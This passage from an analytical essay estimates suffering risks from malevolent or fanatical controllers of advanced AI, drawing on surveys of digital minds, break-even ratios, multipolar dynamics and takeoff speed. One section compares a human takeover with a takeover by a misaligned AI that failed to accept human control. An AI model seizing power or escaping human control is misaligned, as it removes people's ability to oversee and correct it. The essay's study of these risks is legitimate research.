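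Reflection may work best on people with dark traits, the less dangerous type, since some of them would rather not have those traits. For fanatics, a designer could use a procedure that forces the AI's owner to learn without bias, and might persuade them to accept it by telling them that if they are right, learning more can only confirm it. Althaus and his co-authors mention this possibility but expect difficulties, because fanatics are good at explaining away contrary evidence. They also consider aligning AI with fixed principles instead of its owner's wishes. That could help if reasonable people chose the principles, but a fanatic in charge might choose a holy book or *Mein Kampf*.

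Idealisation could raise or lower the estimate. Suppose 10% of fanatical controllers would choose lasting suffering without reflection. If idealisation dissuaded half of them but led 2% of the others to want it, the total would be 5% + 1.8%, or 6.8%. If it dissuaded only one in ten and converted 5% of the others, the total would be 9% + 4.5%, or 13.5%. Idealisation matters only if the AI does it. A ruler who thinks doubt is evil would not choose an AI that questions him, so the AI's developers would have to build idealisation in and prevent him from removing it.

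### Figures for the estimate

The figures for fanatics in the next table start from 25% and assume that one in ten, one in three, or all of those people would act. The survey is less useful for people who are only malevolent, because many narcissists and manipulators have no desire to hurt anyone for its own sake. If a quarter of malevolent controllers are strongly sadistic, and 4%, 20% or 40% of those sadists would make the suffering last, then 1%, 5% or 10% of malevolent controllers would do so. These shares are all illustrative. The last row assumes that sadism and retributivism work independently in someone who is both malevolent and fanatical.

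| Type of controller | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent only | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Fanatical only | 2.5% | 8% | 25% |
| Both | 3.5% | 13% | 33% |

Sadism and a retributive motive may not act independently in people who have both. An ideology that justifies cruelty could make a sadist more willing to act, which would raise the value in the last row. But if the people with a retributive motive are largely the same people who enjoy cruelty, the value should be lower.

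The average probability that a malevolent or fanatical controller would choose lasting suffering depends on how many there are of each type. With the mixtures in the low, middle and high cases for the previous factor, the average is about 1.5%, 6.5% and 19%. Fanatics raise it disproportionately, but in the middle case most of the dangerous winners are malevolent but not fanatical, so the average stays close to the 5% for that type. These figures cover only suffering that the controller chooses, so an estimate still has to add suffering that arises through extrapolation and copying errors.

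## How much suffering would come from cruelty and how much from indifference

The last factor in the product, E[A | C, t, L], is the average amount of suffering once a controller has brought about suffering that lasts. It depends on four quantities:

A = R × n × i × T.

R is the amount of resources, such as energy or computing power, that goes to minds that suffer. Each unit of resources supports n of those minds, i is the average intensity of their suffering, and T is how long it lasts. If i is 1 for some agreed level of misery, A is the number of years that minds spend at that level.

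The same formula applies to controllers who cause suffering through indifference. Such controllers are probably much more common than cruel ones. The share of expected suffering that comes from cruelty therefore depends on how much more suffering a cruel controller would cause than an indifferent one.

### Why the largest amounts depend on digital minds

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If a digital mind needed as much power as a brain, a millionth of the Sun's output could run 2 × 10¹⁹ of them. Biological humans need farmland, air and water, so a star with one habitable planet might support ten billion of them. An estimate of suffering that includes digital minds can therefore be a billion times larger than one that leaves them out, even if the controller never goes beyond one star system.

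Wildlife is the main exception. DiGiovanni cites an estimate that billions of planets in the Milky Way might be able to sustain life. Settlers who spread wild animals to a billion of them would create about a billion times as much animal suffering as there is on Earth, without building any digital minds. DiGiovanni thinks future people may have little reason to create biological life on that scale, though those who value undisturbed nature for its own sake might do it anyway.

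The most detailed forecasts about digital minds come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025. The respondents were mostly researchers on digital minds or AI, philosophers, other academics and professional forecasters. Its questions covered only digital minds that have subjective experience and at least roughly a typical human's capacity to benefit or be harmed.

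| Statement | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone or something will create them at some point | 73% |
| They will exist by 2030 | 20% |
| They will exist by 2040 | 40% |
| They will exist by 2050 | 50% |
| They will exist by 2100 | 65% |

Participants also estimated how fast the population of digital minds would grow if the first one were a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median answers were five years until digital minds together had the welfare capacity of a billion humans, and ten years until they had that of a trillion. Some participants expected much slower growth, so the average answers among those who thought the thresholds would ever be reached were 89 years and almost 500 years.

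A shortage of computing power may not limit growth in the number of digital minds for long. Participants estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a trillion digital minds with the same needs would require 10²⁷ operations per second. Some thought this much effective computing power might already exist when the first digital mind is created, while others thought a trillion minds might require new technology or industry in space.

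Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The seven professional forecasters gave a median of 15% for 2040, compared with about 50% among researchers on digital minds, though seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion. A larger survey they cite found a smaller gap between specialists and others. The median answer among both AI researchers and members of the American public was that AI with subjective experience has a 50% chance of existing by 2050.

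The survey figures may also be too low for this estimate. Many participants lowered their answers because a catastrophe might happen before anyone built a digital mind. In futures where someone gains decisive control, that person has already survived at least some of those dangers, so digital minds should be more likely there than in futures as a whole.

Other experts are far more doubtful. One of Saeri and colleagues' respondents, who had published on the subject, called the chance that present methods lead to conscious AI "exceedingly low", though not zero. Another thought current designs were very probably irrelevant to welfare. A third, however, listed the neglect of AI welfare among the three most worrying risks. The two sceptical comments concern today's methods, and a controller with much better technology could use others, including whole-brain simulations. In Caviola and Saad's survey,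 the median probability that brain simulations could in principle have experiences was 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems.

Researchers have begun to estimate the probability that particular systems are conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a model that calculates this from expert judgments about a system's capacities. Researchers can apply it to both animals and AI, and its developers present it as an early proof of concept.

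An estimator can include this uncertainty by writing p for the probability that digital minds can suffer:

E[A] = p × (amount with digital minds) + (1 − p) × (amount without them).

If there would be a million times more suffering with digital minds than without them, lowering p from 70% to 10% divides the estimate by seven. Some of the earlier factors differ by more than that between their low and high cases. The terms with and without digital minds are comparable only for someone sceptical enough about digital minds to put p at around one in a million.

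### The break-even ratio

An indifferent controller, in this comparison, is one whose projects cause suffering on a vast scale and who does not care enough to prevent it. Let q_I be the share of controllers who are like this and q_C the share who cause lasting suffering on purpose. If the average amounts they cause are A_I and A_C, the two kinds contribute equally to expected suffering when

q_C × A_C = q_I × A_I, or A_C / A_I = q_I / q_C.

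If 20% of controllers are indifferent and 0.5% are cruel, indifferent controllers are 40 times as common. Cruelty then accounts for most of the expected suffering only if a cruel controller causes more than 40 times as much suffering as an indifferent one.

The 0.5% is close to what the estimates in the previous sections imply. In the middle case, 11% of those who gain control are malevolent or fanatical, and 6.5% of these would choose lasting suffering, which is 0.7% of everyone who gains control. The low case gives 0.03% and the high case about 5%. Nobody has comparable evidence about indifference, so the 20% is a guess, and the table shows the results for other values.

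| Share of controllers who are cruel | 5% are indifferent | 20% are indifferent | 50% are indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 170 | about 670 | about 1,700 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 5% | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Malevolent people who do not want lasting suffering may still be more indifferent to it than others, since callousness is one of their defining traits. Fanatics may be too. Althaus and his co-authors expect that fanatical regimes could gain large economic benefits by exploiting digital minds in whatever way is most productive, even if it caused extreme suffering. Suppose that 20% of ordinary controllers would be indifferent, compared with 60% of malevolent or fanatical controllers who do not choose lasting suffering. In the middle case, this second group makes up about 10% of all controllers, so malevolence and fanaticism add indifference in about 4% of cases and cruelty in 0.7%.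 Cruelty then contributes more than indifference to the excess suffering from malevolent control only if it is at least six times worse.

### Resources and intensity

If cruel and indifferent controllers have the same technology and rule for equally long, n and T cancel out, and the comparison depends only on the share of resources each devotes to suffering minds, multiplied by the intensity of that suffering. The next table shows how much more intense the suffering under a cruel controller must be to make the total 40 times worse, if an indifferent controller uses 10% of his resources in ways that cause suffering.

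| Share of resources a cruel controller uses to cause suffering | Intensity needed, compared with suffering through indifference |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,000 times |
| 1% | 400 times |
| 10% | 40 times |
| 50% | 8 times |

A sadist who is satisfied with victims in one star system out of a thousand belongs in the top row. He adds less to expected suffering than his indifferent counterparts unless the suffering he causes is thousands of times more intense. The argument that cruelty dominates therefore relies mostly on fanatics, whose aims can use unlimited resources. In the middle case, just over half of the cruel controllers are malevolent without being fanatical. Leaving them out reduces the cruel share from 0.7% to about 0.3% and raises the break-even ratio from about 30 to more than 60.

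Even a fanatic might cause less suffering than this reasoning assumes if he wants to punish only people who already exist. If he punished 1% of humanity forever, he would have about 80 million victims. An indifferent ruler who ran a trillion digital minds, 1% of them miserable, would have 10 billion, or 125 times as many. For the fanatic to cause 40 times as much suffering as the indifferent ruler, his punishment would have to be 5,000 times as intense as the digital minds' misery. He could cause more suffering with less extreme punishment only if he created new minds and considered them guilty too.

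*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that fanatics could cause astronomical suffering even if they held only 1% of the accessible universe. That claim is about the absolute amount of suffering, and whether the fanatics would cause more than their neighbours depends on what happens in the other 99%. If the neighbours used a tenth of their share in ways that made minds suffer, the fanatics would have to cause about ten times as much suffering per unit of resources, averaged over everything they held, as the neighbours caused in that tenth.

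No scale shows how many times worse one kind of misery is than another, so any number for intensity is partly a moral judgment. Neglected digital workers might feel something like boredom, frustration or the stress of constant correction, and some might be content. A cruel ruler would choose how intense the suffering was and would have no reason to keep it low.

Digital minds might also have a far larger capacity for suffering than people. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%. Some participants thought developers would have no commercial reason to build such minds, but a cruel ruler would not need one. The participants' other doubts would still apply. Welfare may grow much more slowly than computing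 power, and the idea of a capacity 1,000 times greater than a human's may not make sense. Digital minds could also run faster than brains and have more experiences per year, but this would increase the suffering of both digital workers and victims of cruelty.

Because the ratio A_C / A_I is so uncertain, how an estimator averages it can determine whether cruelty or indifference contributes more expected suffering. Suppose the break-even ratio is 40, and ratios of 1, 30 and 1,000 seem equally likely. If we knew how much suffering indifference would cause and were unsure only about cruelty, we would average the three ratios and get about 340, so cruelty would contribute far more. If we instead knew how much suffering cruelty would cause and were unsure only about indifference, we would average 1, 1/30 and 1/1,000. The result is about a third, far above the break-even value of 1/40, so indifference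 would contribute far more. An estimator can avoid this problem by giving a separate range for each amount, in the same unit, instead of estimating the ratio directly.

Differences in duration could matter as much as differences in intensity. Indifferent rulers have no wish for the suffering to continue, so it might end when someone discovered a more efficient way to do the work or persuaded them to care. If the chance of it ending were 1% per century, suffering through indifference would last 10,000 years on average. A fanatic who locked in his values might cause suffering that lasted a thousand times as long. Indifference can become permanent too. DiGiovanni points out that civilisations that settled space before agreeing on moral questions might be too far apart to coordinate afterwards, and that AI could lock in the values of whoever was in charge.

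### The case that aims will decide the outcome

Althaus and his co-authors argue that deliberate harm will come to dominate as technology improves. This argument works well for harm that people cannot yet prevent, such as many deaths from disease. It works less well for harm from indifference, which a ruler could prevent but does not bother to. Whether he prevents it depends on how much he would have to give up and how much he cares. If making a digital worker unable to suffer reduced its output by 1%, a ruler who cared slightly about suffering might accept the loss, but one who did not care at all would refuse. If there were no loss, almost everyone except sadists and zealots would agree to it.

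The philosopher Thomas Metzinger offers some reason to think that the cost of preventing AI suffering could be low. He has warned that conscious AI, which people could copy and run at high speed, might lead to an explosion of artificial suffering. But *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper about how to assess AI consciousness, explains that in his view consciousness alone does not cause suffering. To suffer, a system must also have a model of itself and experiences that feel bad, and it must be unable to recognise its self-model as only a model. On this view, designers could eliminate the risk if they could reliably leave out any one of these conditions.

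If Metzinger is right about the conditions for suffering and they are easy to leave out, indifference would rarely cause suffering, but a cruel ruler would keep them all. Cruelty could then account for most of the expected suffering even if very few rulers were cruel. For example, if designers removed 99% of the suffering that indifference would otherwise cause, a break-even ratio of 40, measured against the original amount, would fall to 0.4.

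However, the capacity to suffer might be useful. Pain helps animals learn what to avoid, and some kinds of AI training also rely on rewards and penalties. DiGiovanni, citing Brian Tomasik, says it is unclear how feasible it would be to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. If it is very easy, vast numbers of suffering workers are unlikely by default, but if it is difficult, some rulers may have too little incentive to try.

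Even a free remedy would help only if people knew their systems needed it. Participants in the survey by Caviola and Saad broadly expected the public to greatly underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare. Their median estimate was that people would create only 37% of digital minds intentionally, although many gave answers close to 0% or 100%. A ruler who thought his machines felt nothing would see no reason to change them. People might eventually correct this mistake as they learn more, as they did with infection, but a machine's experience is much harder to detect than a microbe.

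### The case for indifference

Indifference has probably caused more human-made suffering so far than cruelty has. DiGiovanni describes factory farming as plausibly responsible for a large fraction of all suffering in Earth's history. People killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. Most producers wanted cheap meat, and most buyers hardly thought about the animals. The Industrial Revolution made this possible, so technology increased one kind of unintended suffering during the same two centuries in which it raised human living standards and reduced deaths from infection and hunger.

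The dataset of atrocities that Althaus and his co-authors compiled leaves out the killing of animals for methodological and pragmatic reasons, although they call factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. If a farmed animal's suffering counted for only a thousandth of the suffering of someone who died in an atrocity, four years of meat production at the 2020 rate would cause as much suffering as all 266 million deaths in the dataset. How much an animal's suffering should count is disputed, but if it counts substantially, the historical record does not show that cruelty causes more suffering than indifference.

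Forced labour by digital minds could become a much larger source of suffering than farming. The number of these minds would depend on how much useful work there was, which could grow with every new star system. In contrast, a ruler who caused suffering out of cruelty would have to give up resources he could have used for something else.

Research could also cause suffering. DiGiovanni gives an example from Lukas Gloor. A civilisation might simulate the evolution of life on many planets to learn what kinds of aliens it could meet, so that it could avoid harmful encounters with them. A simulation accurate enough to be useful might contain creatures that really feel hunger and fear, over many generations. The researchers would have little reason to intervene, because relieving the creatures' suffering would take time and make the simulation less accurate.

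The analogy with factory farming is weaker in one respect, because farmers have to use the animals that evolution produced, while designers of digital minds could choose what those minds are like. Participants in the survey by Caviola and Saad thought that happier digital minds might be more productive and easier to sell, that training could connect success at a task with pleasure, and that the minds might be able to change themselves to avoid bad experiences. DiGiovanni adds that cultivated meat could eventually remove the demand for farmed animals. Survey participants also mentioned monotonous work, a lack of legal protection, painful training, and owners who treat their systems as tools as possible causes of suffering.

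Overall, these participants were mildly optimistic. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), their median answer for the net welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one was 5, and about 20% expected it to be negative. But net welfare is the wrong measure for an estimate of suffering. If 900 billion digital minds were content and 100 billion were miserable, net welfare might be positive, yet there would be more than 12 times as many miserable minds as there are people alive today.

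### Whether great suffering is easier to produce than great happiness

Some researchers think vast suffering is more likely than vast happiness to arise by accident, because good futures may depend on many details and great suffering on few. Buhler's worry about careless copies of bad preferences rests on the same idea. DiGiovanni uses this contrast to argue that preventing the worst futures may be easier than creating a utopia. This reasoning suggests that a ruler indifferent to everyone's welfare would be more likely to produce misery than flourishing.

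The argument is weaker if we compare suffering with simple pleasure rather than with a good life. Pleasure may be no more complicated than pain, and nobody has shown that a given amount of computing power could produce more intense pain than pleasure in a mind designed from scratch. Digital minds might not have the biological limits on pain and pleasure that people have. A ruler who cared about neither could create both, in proportions that depended on the work he wanted done.

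The usual reply is that the very worst outcomes need specific causes. Many powerful people want to make the world wonderful, and hardly anyone wants to make it as bad as possible. DiGiovanni cites Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who argue that most intelligent agents have incentives to shape the future towards goals other than suffering. Extremely good futures may therefore be much more likely than extremely bad ones, even if the good ones are more complicated.

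This reply concerns how often the worst futures occur, so it affects the probabilities in the break-even formula rather than the amounts. It also supports giving cruelty a higher intensity than indifference, because if extreme outcomes rarely happen unless somebody aims at them, the suffering that indifferent rulers cause is likely to be well below the worst possible. The main exceptions are threats carried out in a conflict and errors in an AI meant to care about suffering.

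### A malevolent human compared with a misaligned AI

In some futures where no malevolent human takes control, an AI does. The excess suffering due to malevolent control therefore depends partly on how an AI would behave in the same position. Tom Davidson argues in a note for Forethought that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, and says he leans towards thinking it would be.

Davidson first compares the average AI with the average human. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, and people still benefit from behaving badly when nobody notices. Developers can monitor an AI throughout its training and reward only behaviour they recognise as good. Davidson finds today's AI systems nicer, more patient and more honest than most people, and he expects future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

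But both the AI and the human in this comparison would have seized power, so neither would be typical. An AI takeover would show that the AI's developers had failed at something important. Davidson thinks they would mostly have failed to make it accept human control, and that the takeover would be weaker evidence that its other values were bad. A human who took over would be more likely than an AI to act out of sadism or revenge, since developers would try not to encourage either motive in an AI.

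Davidson mentions several considerations on the other side. Many people with dark traits behave badly to get something, and a ruler who already has everything would have less reason to. The values of future AI systems are also harder to predict than human values, so the worst possibilities could be worse. Developers are likely to train future systems increasingly on automated tasks that reward productivity, such as writing software, and less on being kind to people. Such a system might fill the future with things that have no value to anyone.

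A future without value need not contain much suffering, and Davidson's comparison is mainly about how much good a controller would do. For expected suffering, the break-even ratio again matters. DiGiovanni notes that an uncontrolled AI might run a great many suffering computations to make and carry out its plans. A training process could also produce vengeful preferences in an AI by accident, especially if it learns from human data. As an illustration, suppose that 20% of human controllers would cause vast suffering through indifference and 0.7% through cruelty, compared with 50% and 0.1% of AI controllers. If cruelty is K times as bad as indifference, the expected amounts are

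human: 0.2 + 0.007K; AI: 0.5 + 0.001K.

The AI and the human would cause equal expected suffering when K is 50. Below that, the AI would cause more, and above it the human would. Someone who thinks indifference is the main danger should therefore be more afraid of the AI, and someone who thinks cruelty is far worse should be more afraid of the human.

Not everyone who has studied suffering risks shares Davidson's view. In a LessWrong comment on the Forethought note, someone who had been at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing s-risks, recalled that the question came up often there and that several people concluded a human takeover would probably be better in expectation than an AI takeover. The commenter added that Davidson's title says only that a human takeover might be worse, but that many readers had taken it as a claim about which was worse on average.

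The 0.7% covers all human controllers, most of whom are neither malevolent nor fanatical. For malevolent or fanatical controllers, the middle case gives a 6.5% chance of cruelty, and the earlier illustration assumed that 60% of those who aren't cruel would be indifferent. Both figures are higher than those assumed for an AI, so on these numbers the expected suffering is higher under a malevolent or fanatical human than under an AI, whatever the value of K.

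## How takeoff speed and the number of powers change the estimate

The estimate so far has followed one controller at a time. When several powers divide the world between them, each extra power might seem to add to the expected suffering, because any of them could turn out to be malevolent. In the simplest case, the number makes no difference. Suppose that n powers have equal resources and that each has the same probability m of being malevolent or fanatical. Each holds 1/n of the world, so each adds m × 1/n to the expected malevolent share, and together they add

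n × m × (1/n) = m.

The expected share held by malevolent rulers is m whether there is one power or a hundred. With more powers, it is more likely that at least one ruler is malevolent, but each malevolent ruler holds less. If the rulers' characters are independent, the chance that at least one of n rulers is malevolent is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. The table uses m = 5%.

| Number of equal powers | Expected malevolent share of the world | Chance that at least one power is malevolent | Average malevolent share in the futures where at least one is |
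|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 51% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 22% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 8% |

If suffering grows in proportion to the resources a malevolent ruler holds, the expected amount is the same in every row. This is true even if the rulers' chances of being malevolent are correlated. If five rulers shared one ideology, so that all were fanatical or none was, the expected share of resources under malevolent control would still be 5%. The powers can also differ in size, as long as the estimator weights each one's probability by its share of resources. If one power held 60% of the world's resources with a 2% chance of being malevolent, and another held 40% with a 10% chance, the expected share would be 1.2% + 4%, or 5.2%.

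In practice, the number of powers matters because rulers fight, bargain and threaten one another, and because the amount of suffering some of them want does not grow with their resources.

### Rulers with limited wants

More powers mean more expected suffering if a sadistic ruler would be satisfied with victims in one star system. Such a ruler causes the same amount of suffering whether he rules a thousand systems or two hundred. With one power and m = 5%, the expected number of systems with such victims is 0.05. With five powers it is 0.25, because there are five chances of getting such a ruler and each power has enough territory to satisfy him.

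The effect on the total is tiny if some cruel rulers are zealots who would use everything they hold. Suppose half are zealots and half are sadists who would use one system in a thousand. Zealots then cause 99.9% of the suffering with one power and 99.5% with five, and going from one power to five raises the total by less than half of one percent. Satisfied sadists therefore matter to this part of the estimate only if zealots are extremely rare.

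### Contests that leave one winner

The 5% also assumes that every ruler keeps what he started with. If the powers compete until only one is left, the selection ratio matters again. Suppose that five powers compete and a malevolent ruler is three times as likely to win as a non-malevolent one. The winner is then malevolent about 10% of the time, twice the share in a stalemate. The increase would be larger with more contenders, but with five there is a 77% chance that none is malevolent, in which case the advantage has no effect.

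A contest can also favor less dangerous rulers. If dogma made a fanatic only a third as likely to win as each of the other contenders, a fanatic would win about 2% of the time. Winner-takes-all contests are therefore likely to raise the estimate if they are short, but may lower it if they last long enough for fanatics' handicaps to matter.

### Neighbours who might step in

A world with several powers is safer than a world with one because the others might stop a cruel ruler. They might pay him to stop, which could work if he is selfish and has limited wants, or they might remove him by force.

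Intervention by benign powers could have a very large effect. If a benign majority always removed malevolent rulers, then among five powers with m = 5%, malevolent rule would survive only if at least three rulers were malevolent, which happens about once in 860 cases. The expected share would fall from 5% to about 0.1%. If the benign majority acted in only one case out of five, the share would fall to 4%.

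Historical examples support the lower rate. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that the United States entered the Second World War only in late 1941, and might not have entered if Japan had not attacked Pearl Harbor. Powers also support cruel regimes against a common enemy. The Allies fought alongside Stalin, and during the Cold War the United States backed coups against elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. Many people also object to interfering in other countries, sometimes for good reasons, such as the memory of colonialism. A regime that tormented digital minds might provoke even less resistance, because other powers could doubt that the victims felt anything.

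Citizens are unlikely to remove a malevolent ruler themselves. Althaus and his co-authors cite Chenoweth and Stephan's finding that nonviolent campaigns have often brought down governments. But protest at home did not end the rule of Stalin or Mao, who both died in power, and the present regimes in North Korea and Iran have lasted since 1948 and 1979. AI surveillance and propaganda would make an uprising even harder.

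Strong defences make outside intervention harder too. North Korea's economy produces only about $30 billion a year, but its government can threaten enough damage to deter almost anyone from invading. Althaus and his co-authors think defence may become much easier than attack, either because of AI or because of the distances involved in space settlement. A small fanatical regime could then survive next to much stronger and kinder neighbours.

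The same defences would stop that regime from conquering anyone else. With five powers and borders that nobody can cross, the expected malevolent share stays at 5%. If attack were easy, it might rise to 10% because a ruthless ruler won everything, or fall close to zero because the others united against him. Strong defences therefore lower the expected share if a ruthless ruler would otherwise win, but raise it if the others would otherwise unite. Althaus and his co-authors also warn against trying to disempower fanatics at any cost, since that attitude could start a war.

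### Threats and wars

A multipolar world could contain more suffering than a world with one ruler, mainly because its powers can threaten one another. A power with enough computers could threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless a rival gave up territory. The threat works only on a rival that cares about those minds, so a compassionate government would be easier to blackmail than a callous one. If the rival gives in, the minds are not created, but if it refuses, the threatener may create them to make its next threat believable.

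In the middle case from earlier sections, 6.5% of malevolent or fanatical controllers choose lasting suffering. With m = 5%, the expected suffering equals that from a 0.3% chance that a cruel ruler holds the whole world. Among five powers, there is a 23% chance that at least one is malevolent. In worlds where at least one is, a 1.4% chance of a conflict as bad as cruel rule over the whole world would double the expected suffering. A 14% chance of a conflict a tenth as bad would have the same effect. Nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether the true chance is above or below those figures.

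Rational rulers should usually prefer a deal to a war, but a deal requires them to trust each other. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war, though both would have preferred to avoid it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* uses the case to show how a totalitarian government's reputation can make even a small concession too dangerous.

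A fast takeoff would make this problem worse. A government that expected a rival's AI to be far ahead in six months could not rely on any promise the rival made today, because nothing would enforce it once the rival was ahead. Attacking early could then seem safer than waiting.

The number of dangerous relationships depends on how many powers there are and how many of them are autocracies. Althaus and his co-authors report robust evidence that democracies seldom fight each other, but only weak evidence that they fight less overall. Five powers form ten pairs. If four are democracies and one is a fanatical autocracy, four pairs include the autocracy and the other six are probably peaceful. With two autocracies, seven pairs include at least one. If a single ruler holds all the power, there are no pairs.

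Some of this conflict would happen without any malevolent ruler. In a commitment race, for example, each side hurries to bind itself to an unyielding demand before the other does, and both may end up bound to incompatible demands. Althaus and his co-authors say it is unclear how fanaticism would affect such races.

### Why speed affects who decides

Takeoff speed influences how many powers there are, because it determines how much advantage a lead gives. Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest competitor. If AI research became ten times as fast at the leading company and stayed at today's pace elsewhere, the leader would do as much research in four months as the competitor would in 40. The leader might gain decisive control before anyone caught up.

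In that case, the few people who command one company's systems, or can take them over, make the decisions. The estimate then depends mostly on the probability that those particular people are malevolent or fanatical, and the rest of humanity has little effect on it. The deciding group would be larger if competitors' research accelerated too, or if competitors stole the leader's systems.

Dogma and a lack of allies hold fanatical regimes back, but a fast takeoff also gives these weaknesses less time to take effect. If fanatical regimes' economies grew 2 percentage points a year more slowly than others, their output relative to the rest of the world would fall by about 10% in five years and by more than 60% in fifty. People also leave for more open societies when they can, though the most oppressive regimes forbid it. For example, over 70% of Chinese students who earn science and engineering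 doctorates in the United States stay there.

Some of that time could come before takeoff, if AI reaches human ability late and then improves very quickly. The handicaps would then have decades to weaken today's fanatics before the contest began. But new fanatical movements could also form during the wait, and Althaus and his co-authors think that rapid change may drive people towards extreme beliefs, as the turmoil of Weimar Germany did. Extra time may therefore not reduce the total number of fanatics.

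A slow takeoff gives more actors a chance to obtain powerful AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the cost of training a system to any given level of performance keeps falling. The computing used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from models they can download.

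When more actors gain a given capability, the number of powers doesn't necessarily grow, because decisive control depends on being ahead of others. A cult that can run last year's best model may be able to kill many people, but it can't rule the world while governments have a better one. The extra actors mainly raise the risk of terrorism and threats.

A slow takeoff also gives society time to prepare for harmful uses of AI. Bernardi and colleagues divide this preparation into making such uses harder or more costly, stopping attacks from succeeding, and repairing the damage afterwards. For cyberattacks on power stations, this could mean agreements to prosecute attackers abroad, AI that detects intrusions, and spare equipment. These measures would not restrain a ruler who already controlled the strongest AI systems and the police.

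### What evidence there is on speed

Takeoff would be fast if AI began to improve itself without needing more researchers or computers. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps people find better algorithms, but each new discovery tends to be harder than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the first effect wins. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

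s + a × b > 1.

Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient, so they need less computing power to reach the same capability. Then AI capability rises by b%, each 1% of extra capability speeds up discovery by a%, and the more efficient algorithms directly change the speed of discovery by s%. If s were 0.3, the feedback loop through AI, a × b, would have to exceed 0.7. In most industries s is well below 1, which is why steady progress usually needs more and more researchers.

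Cunningham and colleagues quantify the condition with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models from the research organisation Epoch AI. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since the launch of AI coding agents. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index, which would make research about one and a half times as productive at 9% a point and nearly twice as productive at 15%. Only the higher rate would offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

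The 9% comes from reports by people who use AI at work, and these vary widely. Technical workers in one survey put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic, an AI company, reported about 4 times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Cunningham and colleagues think the size of these gains is hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear. In a 2026 note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The evidence therefore suggests that a self-sustaining takeoff has not already begun, but it is of little use for predicting whether one will begin in the next few years.

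People outside the leading companies might not notice when AI self-improvement becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. In a simple version, a value of 0.9 would eventually turn every improvement into ten, so progress could be rapid and still depend on outside effort. At 1.1 the total would grow without limit, but the first few rounds would look almost the same. A company might therefore pass the threshold before its competitors or its government saw any reason to act.

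The acceleration could still stop for lack of human judgment, good data, or computing power for training, experiments or running AI researchers. AI might also get much better at improving AI without getting equally good at planning a war or running a country. Cunningham and colleagues call this "narrow" rather than "broad" capability. In that case, even a very fast takeoff inside a laboratory might not give anyone decisive control.

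Power could stay concentrated even in a slow takeoff. If computing power is the limit, AI may improve slowly but remain controlled by the few companies and states that own most of the computers. An estimate should therefore account for which resources are scarce and who has them, as well as how fast AI improves.

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose files are free to download, gives some idea of how quickly capability spreads at present. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found a gap of three months and 7 points. The gap is wider for some skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test in which models reason about photographs of furniture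 assembly.

At today's pace of progress, these lags are far too short for a lasting monopoly. They leave out models that companies keep for their own use, so the true lead could be longer. A free model also gives its users only part of what the leaders have, because running millions of copies takes an enormous number of computers. If progress sped up tenfold only for the leaders, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

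### How likely a world with several powers is

Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) estimate the chance that transformative AI leads to a unipolar rather than a multipolar world. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that their probability of a multipolar world was close to 50% in 2024, 67% on 30 August 2025 and 74% on 16 January 2026, and suggests that forecasters may see multipolar worlds as increasingly plausible.

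The change is a weak signal. When the forecast stood at 50%, only 54 people had taken part, and the range Metaculus showed for a unipolar world ran from 17% to 74%. A few new participants could move a forecast like that. Forecasters also won't learn who was right until the question resolves, which is due in 2050.

Althaus and his co-authors give other reasons to expect several powers. Even after the Cold War, the United States never controlled the whole world. Several American companies and China are developing advanced AI. Althaus's group estimates that China was about two years behind the United States in mid-2024 and that the gap has since narrowed. Nuclear weapons may continue to deter conquest for some time after AI reaches human ability. If strong defences, automated repression and reluctant neighbours kept each regime in place, the division could last indefinitely.

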